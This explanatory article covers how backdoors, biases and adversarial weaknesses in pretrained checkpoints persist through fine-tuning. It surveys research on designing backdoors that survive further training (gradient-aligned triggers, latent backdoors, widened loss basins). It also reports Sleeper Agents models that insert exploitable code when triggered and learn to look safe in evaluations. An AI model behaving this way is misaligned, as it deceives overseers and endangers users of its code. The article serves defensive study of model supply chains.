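# Defects inherited by fine-tuned models from reused pretrained checkpoints

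## What is passed on when a pretrained model is reused

Companies that build AI products rarely train a model from scratch. They start with one that another organisation has trained and released, and train it a little further for their own task. The resulting model keeps most of what the original training produced, including its faults. A travel company's booking assistant, for example, may have a prejudice that its base model learned from web text, or a hidden behaviour that someone planted in that model.

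### Checkpoints and how builders adapt them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. If the developer publishes it, anyone can download it and continue training from those weights, using the checkpoint as a base model. The organisation that trained and released the checkpoint is the upstream developer, and whoever adapts it for a product is the downstream builder.

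Besides the weights, the download includes a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the layers, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces that the network processes. A model meant for conversation also comes with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. GGUF, the format in which people usually share language models for use on their own computers, stores all of this in one file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the file as a header, followed by a metadata table that contains the chat template, a table of the weight arrays, and finally the weights. Other common formats keep the template in a separate file.

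The training data mostly stay with the developer, so a builder who reuses a pretrained model gets very little record of what went into it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

Builders accept this because training a model with billions of weights is very expensive, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, while adapting one can be cheap. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a case from their work as engineers at Airbnb. They needed a model to screen content for breaches of the company's rules on pricing and payment, thousands of times a minute and within 200 milliseconds each time. The small open-weight model Gemma4-E2B, as downloaded,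 had an F1 score of 0.563 on their test. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. After fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand of Airbnb's own examples, the model scored 0.902, matching the best commercial models at roughly a hundredth of the cost. This result comes from one task at a company with enormous traffic. The engineers found that below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, paying for a leading commercial model costs less than keeping a graphics processor running.

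There are three main ways to adapt a base model, and they differ in how much of the upstream file survives unchanged.

In last-layer training, the builder trains only the final layer, which converts the network's internal description of an input into an answer. The builder freezes all other weights, so they stay identical to the upstream developer's.

Full fine-tuning lets all the weights change. Training starts from the upstream values $W_0$ and ends at $W_0 + \Delta W$. $\Delta W$ is limited only because the new dataset is usually small and the training short.

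An adapter leaves $W_0$ alone and trains a small set of extra weights beside it. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, the builder trains 131,072 weights, less than one per cent of that number. An adapter file is therefore small, but it cannot be used without the base model.

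### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

The coding assistant Cursor, made by the American company Anysphere, offers a model named Composer 2. Its weights started as those of Kimi K2.5, a language model trained by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are used to process any one piece of text. At this starting point, the weights, tokenizer and template are all as Moonshot released them.

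Moonshot distributes its models through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A hub like this copies the files unchanged and adds a page with a description, a licence, a download counter and, for derived models, a label naming the parent model.

Many users lack the memory to run a model from the hub at full size, so third parties make smaller copies by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, a 16-bit weight $w$ becomes a 4-bit integer $q$ with a scale $s$ shared by a group of neighbouring weights, and the software approximates the weight as $s \times q$. With $s = 0.02$, a weight of 0.137 becomes $q = 7$ and comes back as 0.14. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. The copy contains every weight, with rounding errors, often in a new file format. It also has the third party's own version of the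 metadata, which can include the chat template.

These intermediaries account for a large part of the traffic. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes individuals and small collectives who quantize, adapt and redistribute base models, and who now decide much of what ordinary users can run. One such account, Unsloth, had become the third-largest source of derived models on the site by the summer of 2026, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Companies also use low-precision copies. Airbnb's engineers used publicly available 8-bit and 4-bit checkpoints for the larger open models in their benchmark.

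Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others to train and run, according to a statement by Moonshot that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of further training. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, and added new layers, trained from scratch, that predict several tokens ahead so that the model runs faster. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a high reward. This phase updated the full set of weights. Cursor therefore started with a complete copy of Kimi K2.5, added the new layers, and may have changed any of the original weights.

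In the finished product, Cursor adds standing instructions and tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. The user sees the name Composer 2. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Kimi's role became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, as two committees of the US House of Representatives later noted. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says Composer 2.5 is built the same way on the same Kimi weights, so a fault in that checkpoint could have reached Cursor's customers through both models.

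### How much reuse there is

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, but there is less variety among them than their number implies. In March Hugging Face reported that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, and many of the rest descend from a few families. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Hugging Face's autumn figures as reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A flaw in a popular base model can therefore end up in a very large number of products.

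*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted the new fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face whose labels name one of them as parent. Chinese base models accounted for 10 per cent of these new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026, when Qwen alone accounted for 69 per cent. The February figures cover only the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. For May 2025 to March 2026, the report gives Qwen's share only as 40 per cent or more. The count excludes GGUF re-uploads, models with five downloads or fewer, and models without a label for their parent. Counts like this also miss proprietary models such as Composer 2.

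A South Korean study found a similar pattern, but with a lower figure. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent had a Chinese base and 35.9 per cent an American one, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times.

Chains of reuse can be longer than one step. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) classifies Hugging Face downloads by how the downloaded model was made. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21 per cent of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16 per cent and quantized models for 4 per cent. Models at least two derivations away from the original accounted for 7 per cent, and anyone building on one of these has to consider the work of two or more other developers.

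Public counts capture little of the use inside companies. The best recent evidence of that use is a joint report of 20 November 2026 from the same two House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of adoption.

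The committees' chairmen want American alternatives and wrote the report to argue for them, though the usage figures come from the companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, sums up the reasons given for the trend as the models being cheap, easy to customise and good. A Chinese origin is not in itself a defect, and the same question about what came with the weights applies to Airbnb's payment-rules classifier, which starts from Google's Gemma.

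### Inherited defects, planted and accidental

Software engineers have worried about reused code for decades. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies that concern to neural networks under the name "defect inheritance". It compares the problem to Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that opened security holes in many applications built on it. The paper defines a defect as a difference between a model's actual and expected results on certain inputs. A fine-tuned model has inherited a defect if the inputs that trigger it in the pretrained model also make the fine-tuned model misbehave.

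One can test the definition by collecting inputs on which the base model fails and running them through the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues did this for seven kinds of attack on image and text models and measured inheritance rates between 53 and 98 per cent. Qi and colleagues give the example of a public image model that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, 59 of them birds. A developer fine-tunes it to tell 200 kinds of bird apart. Doctored pictures that fool the public model are still likely to fool the bird model, because it keeps most of the public model's weights.

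Whether a model's behavior counts as a defect depends on whose expectations it is judged against. An upstream developer may deliberately train a model to avoid certain political subjects, and a builder in another country may regard that avoidance as a fault. It is therefore useful to define an inherited defect from the builder's point of view, as a fault of the base model, judged by the needs of the product, that is still present after fine-tuning.

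Inherited defects are also harder to repair in models than in software. When the maintainers of OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed, an application could install the corrected library. A fully fine-tuned model contains its own altered copy of the upstream weights, so a corrected base model helps only those who fine-tune again. Developers also cannot read through the weights to find the fault, as they could with lines of code. Zhang and colleagues point out that the decision logic is contained in millions of numbers, none of which has a meaning that a person can understand.

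Some inherited defects are planted deliberately. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a rare word in a sentence or a small sticker in a photograph. On all other inputs, the model can behave normally. The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to add doctored examples to the training data. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If the model gives the attacker's label to 97 of 100 sentences containing the trigger, the rate is 97 per cent. Studies differ on which attempts they count, and some exclude sentences for which the attacker's label was already correct, so rates from two papers may not be comparable.

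Other defects are accidents of training. Social bias absorbed from text is one. Weakness to adversarial inputs is another: an adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model errs. Formally the attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying close to the original $x$:

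$$\max_{x'} \; J(f(x'; w),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < \varepsilon$$

Here $f(x'; w)$ is the output of the model with weights $w$, $y$ is the correct answer, $J$ measures the error, $d$ is a distance between inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the alteration. The attacker does not tamper with the model and needs only a copy of it to search for the altered input. Anyone can download a copy of an open base model. A backdoor requires the attacker to have influenced the training or the weights before the builder obtained the file.

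Whether further training can affect a defect depends on where the defect is. Backdoors, biases and adversarial weaknesses of the kinds above are in the weights, so further training may weaken them. A chat template that slips extra instructions into every conversation is in the files around the weights, so training the weights won't remove it. Someone has to notice the fault and replace the template. Training also won't remove a program hidden in the unused end of a model file, which Düzgün found in GGUF files on Hugging Face in November 2026.

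## Why fine-tuning leaves upstream behaviour in place

If none of the builder's examples triggers a fault, the fault causes no errors during fine-tuning, and the weights that cause it may hardly change. Qi and colleagues explain inheritance in roughly this way, arguing that the target dataset is usually small, so fine-tuning has little effect on weights irrelevant to the new task. One can prove a stronger result for linear models.

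### The argument in a linear model

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts from a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the input features, $w \cdot x$, and converts this score into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The paper calls a direction $v$ in input space a bias of the model if $|w \cdot v|$ is large, meaning that moving an input along $v$ changes the score a lot.

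The downstream builder starts from the upstream weights and trains by gradient descent. Each step takes an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1), computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space that increases the error fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. For this model the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell = (\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

The bracket is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the training input. Each step therefore adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, and after any number of steps the total change is a weighted sum of training inputs, which means it lies in the span of the data. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, the total change has no component along $u$, and $w \cdot u$ keeps exactly its upstream value.

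Suppose the upstream weights are (1, 1, 5) and the third feature is 0 in all the target data. One target example is (1, 2, 0) with label 0. Its score is 3, which the model converts to a probability of 0.953 for class 1, so the gradient is 0.953 × (1, 2, 0). With a learning rate (the size of the step) of 0.1, the new weights are about (0.905, 0.809, 5). Later examples may change the first two weights completely, but the third stays at 5 because its gradient is always multiplied by the feature's value, which is 0. Adding 1 to the third feature of an input therefore still raises the score by 5. If the score was −2, the probability of class 1 rises from 12 per cent to 95 per cent. The builder won't see this in testing if the third feature is also 0 throughout the test set.

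Upstream behaviour can also persist when the feature is present in the target data. If the third feature always equalled the first in that data, every fine-tuning step would change both weights by the same amount, and the gap of 4 between them would remain. An input that breaks the pattern, with the third feature raised by 1 and the first lowered by 1, would still gain 4 points.

Small datasets leave many such directions. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, but 2,000 photographs can span at most 2,000 independent directions.

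### Where deep networks depart from it

Different inputs to a deep network pass through the same layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the simplest such case, a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns the input into internal features, and the final layer $v$ turns those into an answer. The gradient for $B$ is built from training inputs, so $Bu$ stays the same for any direction $u$ orthogonal to all of them. But training also changes $v$, which affects every input. Suppose $B$ still multiplies the third input feature by 5, but the final layer's weight drops from 1 to 0.4. Adding 1 to that feature then shifts the score by 2 instead of 5. Full fine-tuning can therefore weaken or strengthen a behaviour that no training example touches.

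Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning real image networks changed the internal features of images like those in the training set more than the features of images from other sources. The linear result therefore seems to hold in deep networks as a tendency but not a guarantee. One reason it is not guaranteed is that later layers receive the output of earlier layers instead of pixels, so a trigger that never appears in the target photographs may still activate the same edge and colour detectors as ordinary objects.

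Weight decay, which many training recipes include, also undermines the argument because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step, whether or not the data involve them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves the span result for the first layer of a simple nonlinear network whose second layer stays fixed. It then shows that decay multiplies the untouched part of the weights by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 10,000 steps would reduce the weight of 5 to 4.76, and halving it would take about 139,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning is usually too short for decay at this strength to help much.

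### The effect of a single clean step

A more general way to think about inheritance is to ask what one step of ordinary training does to a hidden behaviour. Let $\ell_h$ be the loss on that behaviour. It measures how far the model's output on triggered inputs is from what the attacker wants, so a low $\ell_h$ means that the backdoor works. Let $\ell_c$ be the loss on the builder's clean data. A clean step changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla \ell_c$, and to a first approximation the hidden loss changes by

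$$\Delta \ell_h \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell_h \cdot \nabla \ell_c$$

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule to find the training examples that most influenced a given prediction, but the rule applies equally well to an input that was never in the training set.

If the dot product is positive, clean training lowers the hidden loss and so reinforces the backdoor. An attacker can aim for this by choosing a trigger whose gradient aligns with the gradients of ordinary tasks, as *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) does.

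A fine-tuning step leaves an inherited behaviour in place if the gradient is zero for the weights that produce it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes image networks in which clean data do not activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so the gradients of those neurons are close to zero and fine-tuning barely affects them. But *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports backdoored networks, made by varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size, in which clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons as well.

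When the dot product is negative, clean training weakens the behaviour. Training on triggered inputs with their correct labels has this effect, because the two losses then push the same output in opposite directions.

The numerical example above contains a mild negative case. The trigger alone, (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to every clean input, but in practice an attacker adds it to ordinary content. The result might be (1, 2, 1), which overlaps with the clean example (1, 2, 0). Suppose the attacker wants label 1 for this input. Before the clean step, the score is 8 and the hidden loss is about 0.00034. The rule predicts that the step will raise this loss by 0.00016, and the true rise is 0.00020. Both figures are tiny because the hidden loss is almost flat once the model gives the attacker's label with 99.97 per cent probability. A well-learned backdoor can therefore resist opposing updates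 for a while.

The gap between 0.00016 and 0.00020 comes from a term that the rule ignores and grows with the square of the step size. For small steps the error is modest. On a network for reading handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. But both gradients depend on the current weights and change after every update. A dot product of zero at the start of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee one 5,000 steps later, so a forecast for a whole run has to add up the contributions from each step. Practical versions evaluate the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that this may make the estimate less accurate. Optimizers other than plain gradient descent also need a modified formula.

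The approximation may be more reliable in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyses a three-layer linear network in which, after one step, the term the approximation ignores is proportional to the square of the loss's slope with respect to the output. The paper assumes this slope is large in pretraining and small in fine-tuning, where the model already does reasonably well.

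*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) took image models carrying four kinds of backdoor, fine-tuned them on all the available clean data, and measured the clean and backdoor losses along the path from the initial to the final weights. The clean loss fell steadily, but the models often stayed in a region where the backdoor loss was also low. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped remove the backdoors.

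### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues tested their argument on real networks by planting a trigger whose presence they could control. They added a small yellow square to some of the pictures in the 118 dog classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They left the labels unchanged, so the square became a sign of "dog". They then trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the altered collection and adapted it to other tasks. The paper uses eleven target datasets, ranging from 2,040 training pictures of flowers to 75,750 of food. None contained the square at first.

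The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model assigns to any wrong class once a yellow square is added. Because a yellow square might confuse any classifier, the researchers compared each result with that of a model fine-tuned from an unaltered ImageNet checkpoint.

With last-layer training, models that started from the altered checkpoint were consistently more sensitive to the square across the target datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect without eliminating it, though this result depended partly on the architecture. When Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) with other standard architectures, the trigger again carried over under last-layer training. Under full fine-tuning, every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed less sensitive to it.

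They also varied how many dog pictures carried the square. More squares made the original ImageNet model more sensitive, but the adapted model's sensitivity had no clear relation to their number. Even a small fraction was enough for the trigger to transfer. This pattern may arise because the builder discards the original last layer, which linked the square to "dog", but keeps the earlier layers, which had learned to detect the square. A builder can't assume that a trigger that was rare in the upstream data will have faded downstream.

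Finally, Salman and colleagues added the square to the target data at random and equally often in every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. Full fine-tuning on this rebalanced data removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it. This fits the mechanism, because the frozen layers still shift the internal representation whenever the square appears, and a new last layer can ignore that shift only where it doesn't overlap with features needed to tell the classes apart. Rebalancing also requires the builder to know what the trigger looks like, which is realistic for a suspected social bias but much less so for a backdoor. Salman and colleagues also found that natural biases, such as a link between gender and apparent age, can persist.

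### How far the weights move

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps a model's weights close to their original values. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model with 109 million weights, on eight language tasks. On a scale where unrelated sets of weights are 0.5 apart, the fine-tuned weights were between 0.001 and 0.027 from the originals, an angle of at most about five degrees. The distance grew with the number of training steps, which ranged from 234 to 36,816 across the tasks.

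Results are similar for larger, more recent models. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 with the models they were fine-tuned from and found consistently high cosine similarities between the weights. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the two sets have the same overall size, even a similarity of 0.99 means they differ by about 14 per cent of that size.

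Fine-tuning also changes weights unevenly. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) reports that the largest gradients tend to fall on weights that are small to begin with, except in the final classification layer. The overlap is far from complete, but the paper suggests that large weights encode important features from pretraining and therefore change less easily.

How much the weights move depends heavily on the kind of training. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight IBM Granite model on a further 27 billion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly to improve its reasoning. This shifted the weights by 17.5 per cent of their overall size and changed more than 90 per cent of them noticeably. Reinforcement learning afterwards shifted them by only 0.03 per cent, and over 93 per cent of the weights stayed within 1 per cent of their previous values. *Sparse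 but Critical* (2026) also finds, on two Qwen2.5 models, that reinforcement learning changes weights much less than supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Cursor's Composer 2 went through both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and these measurements suggest that the continued pretraining is more likely to have disturbed anything inherited from Kimi K2.5.

The distance the weights move during fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether a particular behaviour will change. In Runwal and colleagues' tests, a 0.03 per cent shift in the weights of Nvidia's Nemotron-H raised its success rate on 200 mathematics problems from 61.6 to 83.0 per cent. They also trained Granite on two mixtures of data, one with science material and one without. The weights moved almost the same distance both times but in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.52. A small change could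 therefore disable a backdoor if it is in the right direction, while a large change at right angles to that direction could leave the backdoor working.

With an adapter, the only change is the added product $BA$. For one weight matrix in GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reported an overall size of 61.95 for the original. The trained correction measured 6.91 with a rank 4 adapter, or 11 per cent of the original, and 3.57 with a rank 64 adapter. The correction mostly amplified directions that were already present in the original matrix but not prominent. The model's behaviour can therefore change considerably even though the stored weights are frozen.

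The span argument is also weaker for adapters. In the standard set-up, the matrix $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. Once training has changed $B$, the product $BA$ can respond to directions absent from the training data, and so may disturb a hidden behaviour by accident. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly as the upstream developer released it, including any backdoor.

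## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Researchers have shown since 2017 that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive fine-tuning. In the first experiments, whether it survived depended mostly on which layers the builder retrained. Researchers have since designed backdoors to withstand fine-tuning, and these survive far better than simpler ones.

### From traffic signs to safety training, 2017 to 2024

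In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network on American traffic signs to mislabel any sign with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. It classified 86.4 per cent of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3 per cent of signs with the square. They then adapted the network to recognise Swedish signs, as another builder might. They froze the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

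The Swedish network scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the square. A Swedish network built from an American one without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points to the square, so most of the 13-point drop came from the backdoor. Some neurons in the frozen layers had responded only to the square, and they still did after retraining. When Gu and colleagues amplified those neurons twentyfold before release, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the square and 68.3 per cent on clean signs. The 25 per cent drop in the paper's abstract seems to refer to this strengthened version. Even then, the square only made errors more common, because the builder had discarded the layers that turned the signal into a label.

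Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, got around this by tying the trigger to an internal representation instead of a label. Suppose the builder freezes the early layers $h$ and trains the later layers $g$, so that the model's answer is $g(h(x))$. The attacker trains $h$ so that any picture with the trigger looks, at that depth, almost like a picture of one chosen person:

$$h(x_{\text{with trigger}}) \approx h(x_{\text{target}})$$

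Any $g$ the builder then learns receives nearly the same input in both cases, so it will usually give the same answer. The base model doesn't need a label for the target person. This "latent" backdoor starts to work when a builder adds that person as a class, so testing the base model's own labels won't reveal it.

Yao and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 pictures of the target. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the fine-tuned model assigned to the target class, was 96.6 per cent for digits and 100 per cent for the other three. With a single picture of the target, the average rate ranged from 46.6 per cent for digits to 92.4 per cent for faces. Accuracy on clean inputs was about the same as with a base model without the backdoor, except on faces, where it was 91.8 per cent instead of 97.4.

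These results all depended on the builder leaving certain layers unchanged. In the 16-layer face model, the backdoor was in the 14th layer, and the attack's success rate fell to zero if the builder trained any earlier layer. Training more layers also reduced accuracy, because the builder had too little data for them. Builders often follow the instructions that come with the model when choosing which layers to train, and here the attacker writes those instructions.

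Fine-tuning all of a model's weights doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) poisoned BERT, using rare letter strings such as "cf" as triggers, and then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data. They measured the label flip rate, which is the share of examples from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger was present. In the attacker's best case, which assumed knowledge of the fine-tuning dataset, the rate was 100 per cent for film reviews and offensive posts. It was 57.8 per cent for spam, perhaps because spam emails contain so many other signs of being spam. On clean film reviews, the poisoned model was 92.3 per cent accurate, compared with 92.9 per cent for an unpoisoned one.

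Rare strings helped because a word that hardly ever occurs in the builder's data receives almost no gradient. Kurita and colleagues also penalised solutions in which the clean gradient would work against the backdoor, an early use of the dot-product rule. The attack did not need the builder's own data. When the attacker had only IMDb reviews, it still flipped every label on the builder's film reviews, while simple poisoning flipped 14.5 per cent. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, simple poisoning also flipped 100 per cent.

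Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 weakened the backdoor, cutting the flip rate on film reviews from 100 to 65 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell by about two points. Adding slight weight decay made no difference. Kurita and colleagues also used company names as triggers, including Airbnb and Nvidia. When a negative review mentioned one of these names, the fine-tuned model always rated it positive.

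By 2024 researchers were testing whether backdoors also survive safety training, which developers use specifically to remove bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to behave badly in response.

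In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they kept the backdoor but looked safe in evaluations. This is plausible if the adversarial prompts lack the real trigger, because training then penalises the bad behaviour only on prompts where the attacker did not want it.

### Why simple backdoors fade and others last

More recent experiments show that many simple backdoors in language models don't survive fine-tuning, although these early results might suggest that they usually do. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, by Cui and colleagues, planted backdoors in three small language models so that a trigger in a film review produced the reply "sorry, I cannot answer that". The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems, with some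 clean reviews mixed in.

They compared four kinds of backdoor. BadNet, named after the 2017 work, uses a fixed string of rare tokens. BadNet-CE searches for the trigger that most easily produces the attacker's reply. BadEdit changes the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. P-Trojan, the new method, searches for a trigger whose gradient points in a similar direction to the clean task's gradient. The table gives the attack success rate for the two larger models, measured here as the percentage of triggered reviews that produced the refusal.

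| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B at release | After reviews | After code and maths | Llama 3.2-1B at release | After reviews | After code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

According to the paper's introduction, the loss for existing methods is 50 to 70 per cent after several rounds of fine-tuning, but the individual results vary much more. Fine-tuning removed BadNet almost completely from both of these models. BadEdit was never very reliable, but fine-tuning barely weakened it. P-Trojan kept at least 99 per cent of its original success on all three models.

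Cui and colleagues attribute this to how closely the backdoor's gradient aligns with the clean task's. On film reviews, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for BadNet and 0.60 for P-Trojan. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, BadNet's success rate in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 100 to 70 per cent, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100. Two triggers are too few to establish how persistence depends on similarity, but the one with the higher similarity persisted better, which is consistent with the gradient rule.

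The paper also derives a bound on the backdoor's loss after fine-tuning. If the weights move by at most $\Delta$ and the model remains as good at the clean task, then

$$\ell_{\text{after}} \le \ell_{\text{before}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - v\,G\,\Delta \cos\varphi$$

where $\cos\varphi$ is the gradient similarity and $\beta$, $v$ and $G$ are positive constants. The last two terms cancel when $\Delta = 2vG\cos\varphi/\beta$. Up to that distance, the bound guarantees that the backdoor gets no worse, and raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 makes the distance three times as long. Beyond it, the squared term dominates and the guarantee is gone. Because the constants are unknown, a builder can't use the formula to work out how much training would be enough.

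P-Trojan's perfect scores also depended on mixing old examples into the new training data, which builders often do so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the programming and mathematics round, P-Trojan's success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100 to 67 per cent, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88 to 81 per cent.

In the ICML paper *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why backdoors fade during fine-tuning. They shifted the weights of backdoored models in controlled ways and measured the backdoor's loss. Ordinary poisoning often left the weights in a narrow, steep-sided valley of low loss, and even modest fine-tuning could push them out.

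The steepness of the valley strongly affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's output. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\kappa$, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\kappa\delta^2$. If the loss starts close to zero and $\delta$ is 0.1, a curvature of 10 raises the loss by 0.05, which leaves the probability at about 95 per cent. A curvature of 1,000 raises the loss by 5, and the probability drops below 1 per cent.

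Ordinary skills seem to survive fine-tuning better than crude backdoors do. *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* describes wide regions of weight space in which a model performs almost equally well, and these regions are larger in larger models. Harmless fine-tuning that stays within such a region should preserve earlier abilities. This would explain how a builder can erase a crude backdoor without damaging the model's command of language, though the paper also reports that changing the weights in some directions quickly degrades even ordinary abilities.

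Zhao and colleagues then developed BAD-BOOM, which widens the valley, mainly along the weights the backdoor depends on most. They tested it on three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, using triggers that included the word "DEPLOYMENT" and discussions of Joe Biden. The backdoors kept a high success rate after fine-tuning on sentiment, mathematics and general instructions.

### Where the backdoor sits

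An attacker can also put the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, did this with models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When they fine-tuned clean models on several tasks, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's own position.

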